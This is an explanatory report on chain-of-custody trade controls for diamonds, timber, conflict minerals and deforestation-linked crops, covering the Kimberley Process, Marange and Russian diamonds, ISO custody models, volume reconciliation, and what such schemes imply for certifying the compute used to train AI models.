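# Chain-of-custody trade controls on diamonds, timber and conflict minerals, and what they imply for certifying the compute behind AI models

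## Why governments control trade by a product's history

Chain-of-custody trade controls are laws and international schemes that admit or exclude a product based on where it came from and how it was obtained. Most other rules about goods can be checked by examining the goods themselves. A laboratory, for example, can test whether paint exceeds a lead limit without knowing who made it. Since 2003 governments have introduced chain-of-custody controls for rough diamonds, timber, four metals that have funded fighting in central Africa, and farm goods that may come from cleared forest. In each of these trades, a lawful item and an unlawful one can be physically identical, so officials have to judge the item largely by its papers.

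### Why the law relies on records

A rough diamond that paid for a war looks like any other. "We cannot tell where a diamond comes from based on the diamond itself," the gemologist Shigley says in *What country do my diamonds and other gemstones come from*, a page from the Gemological Institute of America. *Methods and Challenges of Establishing the Geographic Origin of Diamonds* (2022) reviews research on trace elements, carbon isotopes and nitrogen content, and finds no study by any method that could determine the origin of a random single stone. Diamonds grow deep in the earth's mantle under much the same conditions beneath several continents, and one deposit can contain the whole worldwide range of carbon isotope values. The review concludes that the only sure method is to record a diamond's origin at the mine and keep that record from then on.

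The way diamonds are traded makes it hard to tell which mine they came from. Dealers sort rough stones into parcels by size, colour and clarity, which mixes the output of different mines. In *International Trade*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee for Congress's audit office, Yager (2002) reported that an expert may recognise the source of an unmixed parcel, but that mixed stones become "virtually untraceable". Cutting and polishing then remove any mark put on the rough stone. Dealers also sold the same rough diamonds back and forth between countries, so world exports were worth three times world production.

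A wood scientist can often identify a plank's genus, but what makes timber illegal usually leaves no trace in the wood. The current text of the U.S. Congress's *Lacey Act Amendments of 1981* (1981), the main American law on illegal wildlife and timber, prohibits trade in trees that were stolen, cut inside a park, cut without a permit, or cut without payment of the stumpage fee (the charge for standing timber). In paper and particleboard, even the species may be impossible to identify, and the US Department of Agriculture's inspection service, APHIS, allows importers to enter a special code instead of the species name (*Frequently Asked Questions About Lacey Act Declaration Requirements*).

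Much the same is true of diamonds. *The role of diamonds in fuelling conflict* (UN General Assembly, 2001) describes conflict diamonds as rough stones "used by rebel movements to finance their military activities", so what matters is who got the money. Yager pointed out that the rivers that deposit diamonds run through both government-held and rebel-held ground, so two stones from one river may differ only in who controlled the bank where a digger found them. Even a perfect test of origin would therefore not fully settle whether a stone was a conflict diamond.

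So the law has to work from records, and diamond records were poor before the first of these schemes. Yager compared the trade statistics that countries reported for 2000. Belgium recorded $355 million of rough diamond sales to the United States, which recorded only $192 million of purchases from Belgium. The Central African Republic produced stones worth $72 million, but the rest of the world reported importing $168 million worth from it. Smuggling and false declarations explain some of this. Yager also listed innocent causes, such as customs officers valuing the same shipment differently and dealers selling off old stock, so neither the gaps nor the statistics themselves could show how much of the trade was illicit.

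Estimates of the conflict share of the rough diamond trade ran from about 3 to 15 percent, according to Yager, and some in the industry disputed the higher figure. Even at 15 percent, a ban on all rough diamonds would have mostly hurt miners and states that had no part in any war. The UN General Assembly recognised that the vast majority of rough stones came from legitimate sources and that many countries depended on the trade, and it called for measures that would not impede lawful business. This made separating conflict stones from legitimate ones more attractive than a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Diamonds and Conflict* found that proposals to end the illicit trade generally centred on a legal means of identifying where stones came from.

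Governments cannot always leave enforcement to the country where the harm happens, because that country may have lost control of its mines or forests, or the goods may leave quickly. The United States had a smaller version of this problem in the nineteenth century, when a hunter who broke one state's game law could sell the birds in the next state, where that law did not apply. The Lacey Act of 1900 made the trade itself an offence. The Congressional Research Service (2014) describes the Act's targets as poaching and "wildlife laundering". Later controls apply the same idea between countries. An importing country can refuse diamonds from an Angolan riverbank that it has no power to police.

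### The basic terms

*Provenance* here means where a product or its inputs came from and under what conditions people produced them. A table's provenance, for instance, includes the forest that supplied the wood and whether the logging was lawful. Diamond officials use the word more narrowly. The core document of the Kimberley Process (2017), the international scheme for rough diamonds, defines "country of provenance" as the last Participant that exported the shipment, where a Participant is a state or customs union that the scheme has admitted. It uses "country of origin" for the place of mining. If a dealer in Dubai re-exports a stone mined in Angola, the country of origin is Angola and the country of provenance is the United Arab Emirates.

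A product's *chain of custody* is the record of everyone who held it and what they did to it, from source to final buyer. For a plank, it would name the logger, sawmill, shipper and timber merchant, with dates and quantities. *Due diligence* is the set of inquiries a company must make about its suppliers before it buys or sells. For example, a coffee importer might ask for a farm's location and check it against satellite images of the forest. An *audit* is an independent check of a company's records and premises. For example, an accountant might compare a diamond dealer's invoices with the stones in the safe.

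*Laundering* means giving goods of forbidden origin the papers or identity of permitted goods. American customs practice before 2003 made this easy for diamonds. Import papers had to show the country of last export, and customs treated that as the country of origin. A dealer in a second country could therefore mix rebel diamonds into a parcel bound for the United States, and customs would treat them as that country's goods.

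### The regimes and their dates

The Kimberley Process covers rough diamonds, including stones that have only been sawn or cleaved, but not polished diamonds. According to the Kimberley Process, southern African producer states began the talks in Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000. The scheme started on 1 January 2003, according to *False Consumer Confidence in Diamonds* (2017) by the campaign group IMPACT. The duty falls on governments. Each Participant undertakes to send a certificate with every export shipment, require one with every import from another Participant, and refuse all trade with non-participants. The Indian Express (2026) counts 60 Participants representing 86 countries, with the European Union as a single member. The definition of a conflict diamond has hardly changed since 2003. It came before delegates again at a meeting in New Delhi that opened on 30 November 2026, according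 to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*, because it leaves out violence by government forces.

Amendments in 2008 extended the Lacey Act to a broad range of plants and timber products. They took effect on 22 May, and importers of certain plants and plant products had to file a declaration from 15 December, according to APHIS's *Lacey Act* page. The importer declares the scientific name, quantity, value and country of harvest. The Act requires no government certificate, but anyone who imports, transports, buys or sells the wood must use due care, meaning the care a reasonably prudent buyer would take to avoid illegal goods. A US charge can rest on a breach of another country's forest law, which some people find puzzling, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The Lacey Act*. APHIS has extended the declaration requirement in stages, and the seventh covers all remaining plant products except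 those made wholly of composite material.

The EU Timber Regulation, adopted in 2010, applied from March 2013. It forbade firms to place illegally harvested timber on the EU market, wherever the trees grew. Whoever first placed the timber on that market had to carry out due diligence. Firms further along the chain only had to record whom they bought from and sold to. The EU Deforestation Regulation is its successor.

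Congress passed Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, to cut the income of armed groups. It covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the countries around it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock markets, issued the detailed rule in 2012. Companies that report to the SEC and need any of the four metals for their products must make a reasonable inquiry into the country of origin and, in certain circumstances, carry out due diligence on the source and chain of custody. They have had to file reports on this since 2014, but they do not have to stop buying the metals. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found no evidence of less violence in eastern Congo.

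The **EU conflict minerals regulation**, adopted in 2017, has put the duty on importers since 1 January 2021. It covers the same four metals and their ores, but from conflict-affected and high-risk areas anywhere in the world. Firms that import more than a set amount in a year must carry out due diligence on their suppliers and have outside auditors check the work. A manufacturer that buys finished components containing the metals has no duty, which is nearly the reverse of the American arrangement.

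The EU Deforestation Regulation, adopted in 2023, covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber, soy and wood, as well as many products made from them, such as chocolate, furniture and tyres. The firm that first places the goods on the EU market, or exports them, must be able to show that they are deforestation-free and were produced in line with the laws of the country concerned, according to *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026) by the Irish law firm Matheson. Before the sale, it must also file a due diligence statement in an EU information system, though small growers in low-risk countries file a simplified declaration instead.

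The EU has delayed the start of its Deforestation Regulation more than once. It now applies from 30 December 2026 to large and medium firms and from 30 June 2027 to most micro and small ones, according to the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments in the implementation*. Small firms that the Timber Regulation already covered do not get the extra six months, according to George Z. Georgiou & Associates' *Navigating The EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026). The list of goods is also still changing. In September 2026 the Commission removed cattle hides and added instant coffee, and firms have until 30 December 2027 to comply for newly added goods, according to *Pirkėjams* (2026) by the Lithuanian broadcaster tv3.lt.

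### The same question about AI models

This question arises for AI because governments restrict the chips used to train models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI processors to China, and it has changed the limits several times. A government that restricts such chips has a reason to care what people make with them. A developer who gets controlled chips (AI processors whose export or use a government restricts) from a smuggler can train a model on them and sell access to it anywhere. The finished model is a file of numbers, and an official could not easily tell it from a lawfully trained one. Export law already takes a product's inputs into account in some cases. For example, a chip from a foreign factory can fall under American control because the factory used American equipment. A government might extend that reasoning and treat the model itself as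 a product made with a controlled input. It would then want evidence of *compute provenance*, meaning which chips trained the model, whether the developer held them lawfully, where they ran and how much computation they did. As with a diamond, much of that evidence would have to come from records kept at the time.

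## What is certified: place of origin, legality or freedom from harm

A certificate that travels with a shipment can support three claims: that the goods came from a particular place, that their producers obeyed the law, or that producing and selling them did not cause a specified harm, such as funding a war. Buyers tend to confuse these claims, but any one of them can be true of a product when the other two are false.

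A product can have an accurate origin label, be legally produced or be free from harm without meeting the other two conditions. A label giving Peru as a plank's origin is accurate if the tree grew there, even if the loggers stole the tree and shot at the villagers who objected. A licensed diamond mine might pay its taxes to a government that spends them on invading a neighbour, and a dealer might then sell the stones as Botswanan. A villager in a peaceful district might dig up a diamond without a licence, and a smuggler might export it as the next country's. No armed group made money from that stone, but the digging was illegal and the papers name the wrong country.

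Laws differ in which of these claims they cover. The Lacey Act mostly concerns legality. The EU Deforestation Regulation also tests for harm, refusing goods from land cleared of forest after 2020 even if the farmer's government permitted the clearing.

### What a Kimberley certificate vouches for

The Kimberley certificate is a claim about harm, not a proof of origin or general legality. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), which put the scheme into EU law, reprints its founding text. Exporters may ship a "parcel of mixed origin", with stones from two or more countries, and EU officials record the country of origin only "where known". Traders who comply with the regulation must still meet all their other legal obligations.

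The harm is defined narrowly. Conflict diamonds are rough stones used by "rebel movements or their allies to finance conflict aimed at undermining legitimate governments". The text ties this definition to resolutions of the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

Each part of the definition leaves something out. It covers rebel movements, so it excludes violence by a government's own army or police. The word "allies" could extend it to a government that backs rebels in another country, as Liberia's did in Sierra Leone, but not to one that attacks its own miners. It also excludes a gang that seizes a mine only to get rich, because the gang is not trying to undermine a government. Conditions at the mine don't count either, so if soldiers force children to dig and the proceeds go to the state, the stones are not conflict diamonds.

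The definition fitted the wars of the 1990s, when rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone sold diamonds to buy weapons. It fits fewer cases now. Ellah Muchemwa, director of the African Diamond Producers Association, said in 2025 that there are fewer rebel movements than when the scheme began, according to *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025), a report in the jewellery trade magazine JCK. Yet the Kimberley Process still describes its certificate as showing that diamonds are "conflict-free", a phrase that does not mention rebels.

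### Marange

The gap became obvious in Zimbabwe. After diamonds were found at Marange, in the east of the country, in June 2006, many unlicensed miners moved in and smuggling flourished. The army took the fields by force in October 2008. Troops fired on unarmed miners from helicopters, and soldiers overran the nearby villages. They killed more than 200 people in about three weeks, according to witnesses interviewed by Human Rights Watch (2009). The organisation also documented torture and the forced labour of adults and children under military control.

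Zimbabwe's deputy mining minister told a Kimberley meeting in Namibia that security forces had killed nobody, and that the operation had brought order to a field where about 30,000 people had gone to dig, the Mail & Guardian reported. Human Rights Watch's *Deliberate Chaos*, a follow-up from June 2010, found that the killings had decreased, but that the army still held most of the fields despite a government promise to withdraw it, and that soldiers were smuggling stones on a large scale.

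The violence and smuggling at Marange did not make its stones conflict diamonds, because the army served a recognised government. Members of the Kimberley Process could object to the smuggling, since each undertakes to keep internal controls over its diamonds. The argument over Marange was therefore formally about Zimbabwe's controls, although the campaigners' main complaint was about the violence.

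In June 2011 the scheme's chairman, Mathieu Yamba, approved exports from Marange without the required consent of all member states, and the campaign groups attending as observers walked out. They later announced a boycott of the November plenary in Kinshasa, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Politics, Principles and Practice* (2011). By early November the scheme had cleared the exports anyway. Global Witness and three other groups complained in *Kimberley Process lets Zimbabwe off the hook (again)* (2011) that it had given up its main leverage, because Zimbabwe had not yet carried out its promised reforms.

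Global Witness, a campaign group that had exposed the conflict diamond trade in 1998 and helped to set up the scheme, left it in December 2011. Campbell's *Global Witness Leaves Kimberley Process* names the Marange decision as the immediate cause. The group's statement also cited conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire and years of open rule-breaking by Venezuela, and called the scheme "an accomplice to diamond laundering". The complaints about Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela are about enforcement, and a better definition of conflict diamonds would not have resolved them. The complaint about Marange, in Zimbabwe, is partly about the definition, because a perfectly enforced scheme could still have certified stones from a field that an army had seized by shooting the miners.

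The industry responded that the critics should have stayed. Eli Izhakoff, then president of the World Diamond Council, which represents the trade in the scheme, conceded that the system was imperfect but said nobody could contribute to it from outside, according to Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011).

### Russian diamonds after 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raised the same problem on a much larger scale. Russia mines around a third of the world's diamonds, according to *Kimberley Process* (2025), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Russia's army is a state army fighting another state, so a Russian stone can carry a valid Kimberley certificate. The link to the Security Council does not solve this, because Russia has a veto there.

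The G7 countries and the EU therefore acted outside the Kimberley scheme to ban Russian diamonds by place of origin. The EU's ban on direct imports began on 1 January 2024. On 1 March 2024 the EU extended it to Russian stones of one carat or more that were cut and polished elsewhere, and that September it lowered the threshold to half a carat. Without this extension the ban would have missed much of the trade, because India cuts and polishes over 90 percent of the world's diamonds, according to an Indian official quoted by Asianet Newsable (2026), and a polished stone needs no Kimberley certificate.

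Under a ban by origin, governments judge once that Russian diamonds pay for the war, and customs officers then only have to establish where a stone was mined. They must rely on records, and Kimberley papers may not show the origin of rough diamonds that travelled in a mixed parcel. The EU therefore planned a compulsory traceability system to follow each stone from the mine. It was due to start in September 2024, but the EU has postponed it more than once, letting importers rely on documentary evidence of origin in the meantime. In November 2025 the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, still listed effective tracing of origins among the things the EU wanted from the Kimberley Process. It also complained that the scheme had been "prevented from discussing" Russian diamonds.

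### Attempts to widen the definition

Reformers have tried for more than a decade to bring the definition closer to cases like these. Some time after September 2011, the scheme's chair circulated answers to objections in the Kimberley Process's *"Frequently Asked Questions" Concerning a Revised Definition of "Conflict Diamond"*. The definition under discussion would have covered armed force between states, protracted fighting within a state, and systematic violence, provided the violence was related to diamonds, but not isolated incidents. The scheme could have refused certificates to particular mines without stopping the rest of a country's trade, as it had done in the east of the Central African Republic in 2011.

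As worded, the definition could have covered Marange and perhaps Russia. But the chair also expected members to agree by consensus on the procedures for invoking it. If invoking it also required consensus, the accused government could block the finding, however broad the wording.

Rapaport reported that the World Diamond Council later proposed its own text, which covered stones that "public security forces" or private armed groups used to get rich through illegal control, extortion or the dispossession of people. A three-year review ended in New Delhi in November 2019 without the required consensus, and the next attempt failed in Gaborone in 2022.

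In May 2025 the African producers proposed wording that seemed likely to pass. It added militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies and other non-state actors to the definition, and extended it to systematic or widespread violence, but still left out governments. JCK reported that 30 countries backed it at the Dubai plenary that November, including every African state present. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine voted against it because they wanted violence by "state actors" included, and under the consensus rule their votes blocked it. African delegates replied that such language would violate their sovereignty.

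Hans Merket, a researcher in the scheme's civil society coalition, thought the attempt was doomed from the start. He told JCK that the EU would never accept a new definition in a scheme that certified Russian diamonds as conflict-free. This seems the best explanation of why governments voted down the African text, which they would probably have welcomed a few years earlier. It also makes the failure in Dubai poor evidence that a wider definition is unworkable, since most members were willing to adopt one.

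A session in May 2026 made no progress on the definition of conflict diamonds, according to Rubel & Ménasché's *The Kimberley Process Session Focused on the "3 Cs"*. Members took it up again at the New Delhi plenary, which ran until 4 December 2026. At the opening, the World Diamond Council's new president, Ronnie VanderLinden, asked for a decision that week instead of another review cycle, IDEX Online reported on 1 December. India, which chaired the meeting, spoke of a consensus communiqué and the future of the secretariat. As of that report, members had not agreed on any change.

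### The American label "DRC conflict free"

The United States tried a different way of telling buyers about harm. Section 1502 defined a product as "DRC conflict free" if the four metals in it had not financed or benefited armed groups in the Congo or its neighbours. Under the SEC's rule, a company that could not establish this after due diligence would eventually have had to state in a report to the SEC and on its website that its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

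In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, the federal appeals court in Washington held in 2014, and again in 2015 after a rehearing, that this part of the rule violated companies' freedom of speech. The SEC had defended the phrase as a plain factual disclosure. The majority thought that it conveyed moral responsibility for the Congo war, and that the government could not make a company condemn itself in those terms. The majority suggested other ways to inform the public, such as letting companies describe their findings in their own words or having the SEC compile a list from their filings. The judge who dissented in 2015 regarded the statement as truthful and factual.

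The wording mattered because most of the companies affected did not know where their minerals came from. GAO estimated that in 2023, 62 percent of the companies that carried out due diligence reported that they could not determine the origin. "Not found to be conflict free" is literally true of such a company, but a shopper would probably read it as an accusation.

The rest of the rule survived, so companies still had to investigate and file. But two weeks after the 2014 decision, the SEC's staff announced that no company had to use any of the labels, and that a company needed an outside audit only if it chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". That label lost most of its use to buyers because they could learn almost nothing from its absence. A company might have left it off because it knew nothing about its suppliers, or because it had checked them carefully but decided the audit wasn't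 worth the money.

### Narrow and broad definitions

One argument for a narrow definition is that it is easier to apply. VanderLinden argued in New Delhi for wording that governments can apply and traders can put into practice. An export official can check a shipment against a list of rebel-held areas more easily than he can judge whether violence around a mine is "systematic". A narrow definition can also win consensus. The Kimberley text commits members to respect state sovereignty, and producer governments joined a scheme aimed at their enemies, so they might well leave if it were aimed at them. The World Diamond Council made a version of this argument after Dubai, complaining that the Western governments wanted the scheme to reach into state decisions when it "is not a political or a security body", according to Creamer Media's *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition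 of conflict diamonds* (2025).

I think the main advantage of the narrow definition of conflict diamonds was that governments would sign it, not that it was easier to verify. It can be very hard to establish whether rebels profited from a given parcel, particularly after dealers have mixed it with others. At Marange, the army held the fields openly. The government disputed the killings, but outside researchers could establish who controlled the mine, and a definition based on control by abusive soldiers would have been no harder to apply than the present one.

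The case for a broad definition is that buyers rely on the wording of the label. Someone who buys a "conflict-free" ring probably believes that nobody was shot to obtain the stone, and is unlikely to distinguish between shootings by rebels and shootings by others. IMPACT called the result false consumer confidence. After an earlier New Delhi plenary, the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *Press release on behalf of the Civil Society Coalition* said that the certificates gave no guarantee that purchases were "not tainted with blood". On this view, a narrow certificate can be worse than none because it reassures people who would otherwise ask questions.

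In answering objections, the Kimberley chair also warned that if the scheme does not keep up with what buyers expect, the market will make its own judgements and may not treat all producing countries equally. Something similar happened with Russia, except that governments made the judgement and imposed a country-wide ban regardless of conditions at any particular mine.

Some of the dispute would go away if the certificate listed only the country, the mine and whoever controlled the site, and each importing government decided what to accept. Members would then not have to agree on which violence counts. But such a certificate is useful only if the record of origin stays with the stones, and the scheme lets dealers mix stones from different countries in one parcel.

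## Custody models: how goods and their records are kept together

Goods from several sources can sometimes be mixed without spoiling their record. If a dealer combines two parcels of rough diamonds that both meet the Kimberley rules, every stone in the new parcel still meets them. Nobody can now tell which country a given stone came from, but that matters only to buyers who want to know the country. If one of the parcels came from rebels, though, mixing is a problem for every buyer, because any stone might have come from that parcel.

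*Chain of custody* (2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines five custody models, which are sets of rules about what a firm may mix and what it may then tell its customers. The models work for any characteristic that a buyer cannot see, such as legal logging or the absence of child labour. A firm may not use the standard alone to support a claim about its goods, because even stolen timber can have a perfectly kept chain of custody.

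Under *identity preservation*, the goods come from a single source and every firm in the chain keeps them apart from all others. The buyer of such a plank can conclude that the wood has the certified characteristic and came from one known forest.

*Segregation* lets firms mix certified goods from different sources, but never with uncertified goods. The buyer can conclude that all the wood in a plank is certified, but can't tell which forest it came from.

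Under *controlled blending*, a firm mixes certified and uncertified goods in a known proportion that holds for every batch, so a batch labelled 25 percent certified actually contains 25 percent certified material.

*Mass balance* also allows mixing, but the certified proportion only has to hold on average. Over a set period, the firm may not sell more material as certified than it bought as certified, after allowing for processing losses. The buyer can conclude that the firm bought a matching quantity of certified material, but the item itself may contain none of it.

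*Book and claim* separates the record from the goods. A producer sells certified goods as ordinary ones and separately sells a credit, possibly to a different buyer, for the right to claim the certified characteristic. Green electricity works this way because nobody can direct a wind farm's output to a particular house. The buyer of a credit can conclude only that someone produced a matching quantity of certified goods and, if the registry works, that nobody else is claiming that quantity.

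Some buyers want the plank they buy to be certified wood, while others only want their money to support certified forestry somewhere. ISO points out that mass balance and book and claim satisfy only the second group, and that sellers should make this clear on the label. A firm may pass goods on under a weaker model than its supplier used, but not under a stronger one. For example, a furniture maker that buys planks under mass balance cannot sell its tables as segregated, no matter how carefully it runs its own workshop.

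### One sawmill under each model

Suppose a sawmill buys 100 tonnes of certified logs and 300 tonnes of uncertified logs in a month. Half the weight becomes planks and the rest becomes sawdust and offcuts, so the mill produces 200 tonnes of planks.

| Model | What the mill may sell as certified | What a plank sold on those terms contains |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preservation | 50 tonnes, if the certified logs all came from one forest and the mill saws them separately | Only wood from that forest |
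| Segregation | 50 tonnes, if the mill saws the certified logs separately | Only certified wood, from any of the certified forests that supplied the mill |
| Controlled blending | 200 tonnes, in batches labelled 25 percent certified | Either all certified wood or none, though a quarter of each batch is certified |
| Mass balance | 50 tonnes labelled certified, or 200 tonnes labelled 25 percent certified on average | Possibly no certified wood |
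| Book and claim | No planks, but credits for 50 tonnes of planks | Possibly no certified wood, and the credit's buyer may get the planks from another mill |

Controlled blending suits particleboard better than planks, because wood chips mix thoroughly while each plank comes from one log. Under mass balance, the mill can choose which 50 tonnes to label, so it could send a customer labelled planks sawn entirely from uncertified logs without breaking any rule. If it chose at random, a labelled plank would have a one in four chance of coming from a certified log.

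This does little harm if the other 300 tonnes are ordinary legal timber. If they are stolen, a customer who paid extra for certified wood may receive stolen wood even though the paperwork is accurate. ISO therefore requires a scheme's rule-setters to define minimum requirements for all inputs wherever a model allows mixing. A scheme might require every log to be legal and use mass balance only for a further claim, such as sustainable forestry, because mass balance cannot ensure that every log is legal.

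### Volume reconciliation

Each of these models needs somebody to check quantities, because an auditor cannot watch every log go through the saw. *Volume reconciliation* means checking that a site's declared output could have come from its declared input. If L is the legal input, y the processing yield and Q the output that the firm sells as legal, then Q is plausible only if

Q ≤ y × L.

With 100 tonnes of legal logs and a yield of 0.5, the mill can account for at most 50 tonnes of planks. If it sells 60 tonnes as legal, at least 10 tonnes must have come from somewhere else.

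A dishonest mill can raise its limit on legal planks by overstating its yield or its supply of legal logs. If it has 100 tonnes of legal logs and declares a yield of 0.6 instead of the true 0.5, its limit rises from 50 to 60 tonnes, so it can saw 20 tonnes of stolen logs and sell the extra 10 tonnes of planks as legal. Alternatively, its suppliers' papers might show 140 tonnes of legal logs when only 100 exist, a fraud that loggers in the Amazon have committed by listing trees that were never there. At the true yield, the limit is then 70 tonnes, which leaves room for 40 tonnes of stolen logs. The two false numbers multiply, so a mill that uses both gets a limit of 84 tonnes and room for 68 tonnes of stolen logs, compared with a total of 60 if the two methods' separate gains were simply added.

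The yield is hard to police because it varies with the species, the size of the logs and the condition of the saws. ISO requires an "accurate and justifiable" conversion factor for each product at each site, but the firm being checked determines it. A regulator could impose a standard yield instead, but a mill that wastes more wood than the standard allows could then make up the difference with illegal wood. At a standard of 0.55, a mill that achieves 0.45 can sell 10 tonnes of illegal planks for every 100 tonnes of legal logs it buys, without misreporting those purchases.

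A mill may saw logs that it bought last year, so L has to include opening stock and exclude logs still in the yard. ISO wants mass-balance books to balance over as short a period as possible, and credits to expire. Otherwise a firm could save up credits and attach them to whatever it sold later.

Even if the numbers are accurate, passing the test proves only that the declared output was possible. The mill could sell 20 tonnes of its legal planks for cash, without papers, and replace them with 20 tonnes of illegal planks, and Q would still be 50 tonnes.

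The same test works for a whole country. Sorting rough diamonds loses almost no weight, so y is close to 1, and a country that imports none should not export more than it mines, apart from old stock. The Central African Republic's figures for 2000 failed this test badly, but they were in dollars, and valuations of the same stones vary more than their measured weights. Under the Kimberley rules, as reprinted by the Council of the European Union, members should publish production figures twice a year and trade figures every quarter, in carats as well as dollars.

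### Where goods lose their identity

Some processing steps only separate goods from their records, while others mix the material itself. Sawing a log removes any tag or paint mark on its end, but the mill can preserve the wood's identity by sawing one forest's logs at a time and labelling each bundle. A factory can likewise track each diamond by number through cutting and polishing. Sorting diamonds into mixed parcels destroys their identity only because dealers keep records by the parcel and not by the stone.

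Smelting melts ore from dozens of mines into one batch of metal that nobody can separate again. Pulping mixes wood in the same way, and storage tanks mix palm oil. Laboratory tests can sometimes identify part of a mixture's origin, but a company that wants to be sure has to check the inputs before they are mixed. A smelter can therefore be a choke point, meaning a stage of a supply chain with so few firms that controlling them controls most of the trade.

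### Parcels of mixed origin

The Kimberley scheme in effect uses segregation. It shuts out uncertified stones and requires tamper-resistant containers, but a dealer may combine certified stones from different countries. Under the text reprinted by the Council of the European Union, the certificate must name the country of origin only for unmixed parcels. American rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) required traders to fill the origin field with asterisks if the parcel was mixed.

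Suppose a dealer in Dubai buys one parcel of diamonds from Angola and another from Botswana, mixes them and exports the result to Antwerp. The new certificate names the United Arab Emirates as the exporter and may name no mining country. The certificate is still true, because Kimberley rules allow compliant parcels to be mixed. But the mixed parcel is only as reliable as the controls in the weakest member country that handled the stones. If Angola's officials let rebel stones into the first parcel, nobody in Antwerp can pick them out, and the certificate may not mention Angola.

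Segregation does not preserve the record of which country a diamond was mined in, and the ban on Russian diamonds depends on that record. Since 1 March 2025, the EU has required Kimberley certificates for imports of mixed-origin rough diamonds to list every country of mining, according to the guidance *FAQs sanctions Russia diamonds* (2025). The Antwerp World Diamond Centre, the city's diamond trade body, tells importers in its *EU Import Guidelines* (2025) that certificates without this list will be rejected, except for older stock that the sanctions exempt.

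A list of a parcel's countries of origin is enough for the ban, even though it doesn't show which country each stone came from. If the list is accurate and Russia is not on it, no stone in the parcel is Russian. The rule also covers mining companies that combine their own output from several countries, according to AWDC's *Ensure Smooth Import through Diamond Office*. Parcels that already hold a certificate from the G7's checks may still be labelled "Mixed Origin", so importers further down the chain have to trust the earlier check.

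The rules for polished stones are looser. The importer signs a statement that, to the best of their knowledge and on the documents available, the diamonds are not Russian, and the authorities can ask for supporting evidence. The Responsible Jewellery Council's *RJC Standards Guidance* (2013) notes that a stone cut in the country that mined it may never have had a Kimberley certificate. Its paper trail then has to start with the factory's records.

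### What the laws require, and the cost

Most of these laws do not prescribe a custody model, but what they forbid implies one. The Lacey Act lets a mill arrange its yard as it likes but bans the sale of stolen wood, so a mill that sells planks from stolen logs violates the Act even if it sells them under mass-balance papers. The EU Timber Regulation had the same effect on whoever first sold the wood in the EU. Section 1502 allows any mixing because it bans no purchases.

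The EU Deforestation Regulation rules out mass balance. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, explains that mass balance cannot guarantee that the goods reaching the EU are deforestation-free. At every step, companies must keep deforestation-free goods apart from goods of unknown origin or from cleared land. They don't have to keep each farm's crop separate, so a trader may pour soy from several hundred compliant plots into one silo.

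The trader must then declare all the plots that could have contributed to a shipment. For a 1,000-tonne silo that never quite empties and where the oldest grain always leaves first, the European Commission accepts a declaration covering at least the last 2,000 tonnes that went in, twice the silo's capacity. A trader who ships 300 tonnes may not list only enough plots to have grown 300 tonnes. That would be mass balance, since the grain in the ship might have come from plots missing from the list.

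Traders in bulk crops object that segregation is expensive. A port with one silo and one conveyor needs a second set, or has to empty and clean the first between loads, and a small farmer's crop may share several trucks and warehouses with other farmers' crops before it reaches the port. Mass balance would need little more than bookkeeping and would still direct money to farmers who had cleared no forest.

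The main reply is that mass balance cannot enforce a ban. If a quarter of a trader's soy comes from newly cleared land, mass balance lets the trader ship any of that soy to Europe, as long as the records show enough compliant soy. Keeping compliant crops separate also costs less than it first appears, because they can share a silo with each other, and a port that ships only to Europe needs no second handling line. Companies can still use mass balance for other claims. *Mass balance*, from the labelling organisation Fairtrade, explains that Fairtrade cocoa is usually blended after import into the EU. A chocolate maker can therefore mix Fairtrade and ordinary beans, provided that both meet the Deforestation Regulation.

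If one plot in a mixed batch is found to be on land cleared after 2020, and the trader cannot separate its crop, none of the batch can be sold in the EU. Suppose each plot independently has a 0.1 percent chance of being on such land. A batch from 30 plots then has about a 3 percent chance of being unsaleable, and a batch from 300 plots about 26 percent. A trader can reduce that risk by checking each plot more carefully or making batches smaller, but the cheapest way may be to buy from a few large farms and stop buying from small ones.

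## Certificates issued by governments: the Kimberley Process

Dealers can safely mix certified diamonds only if officials in every exporting country have kept rebel stones out of the trade. The Kimberley Process relies on those officials but has little legal force of its own. Its core document lists what Participants "should" do. According to *Find answers to the big challenges we face*, a page on the scheme's website, the scheme is neither an international organisation in the strict sense nor a legal agreement between states. The rules bind diamond traders only because each Participant has written them into its own law.

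### How a parcel travels

Suppose a digger in Sierra Leone finds diamonds in a riverbed and sells them to a local dealer, who sells them to an exporter in Freetown. The Kimberley Process core document leaves control of this stage mostly to the government of Sierra Leone. Each Participant must have internal controls designed to keep conflict diamonds out of its exports, but the document only encourages governments to license diggers and dealers, make dealers keep daily records and retain them for five years, and route cash purchases through banks. Sierra Leone has to rely largely on what diggers and dealers write down, whereas a country with a few large mines can fence them and weigh what comes out.

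The exporter takes the parcel to a government office and declares that the stones are not conflict diamonds, a step that amendments made compulsory from 2015. An official validates a certificate and seals the stones in a tamper-resistant container, with the certificate inside or attached. The certificate has a unique number, an expiry date, the names of the exporter and importer, the weight and dollar value of the shipment, and a printed statement that the diamonds "have been handled in accordance with the provisions" of the scheme. An official who has followed the national procedure can truthfully sign this without knowing who controlled the place where the diamonds were mined.

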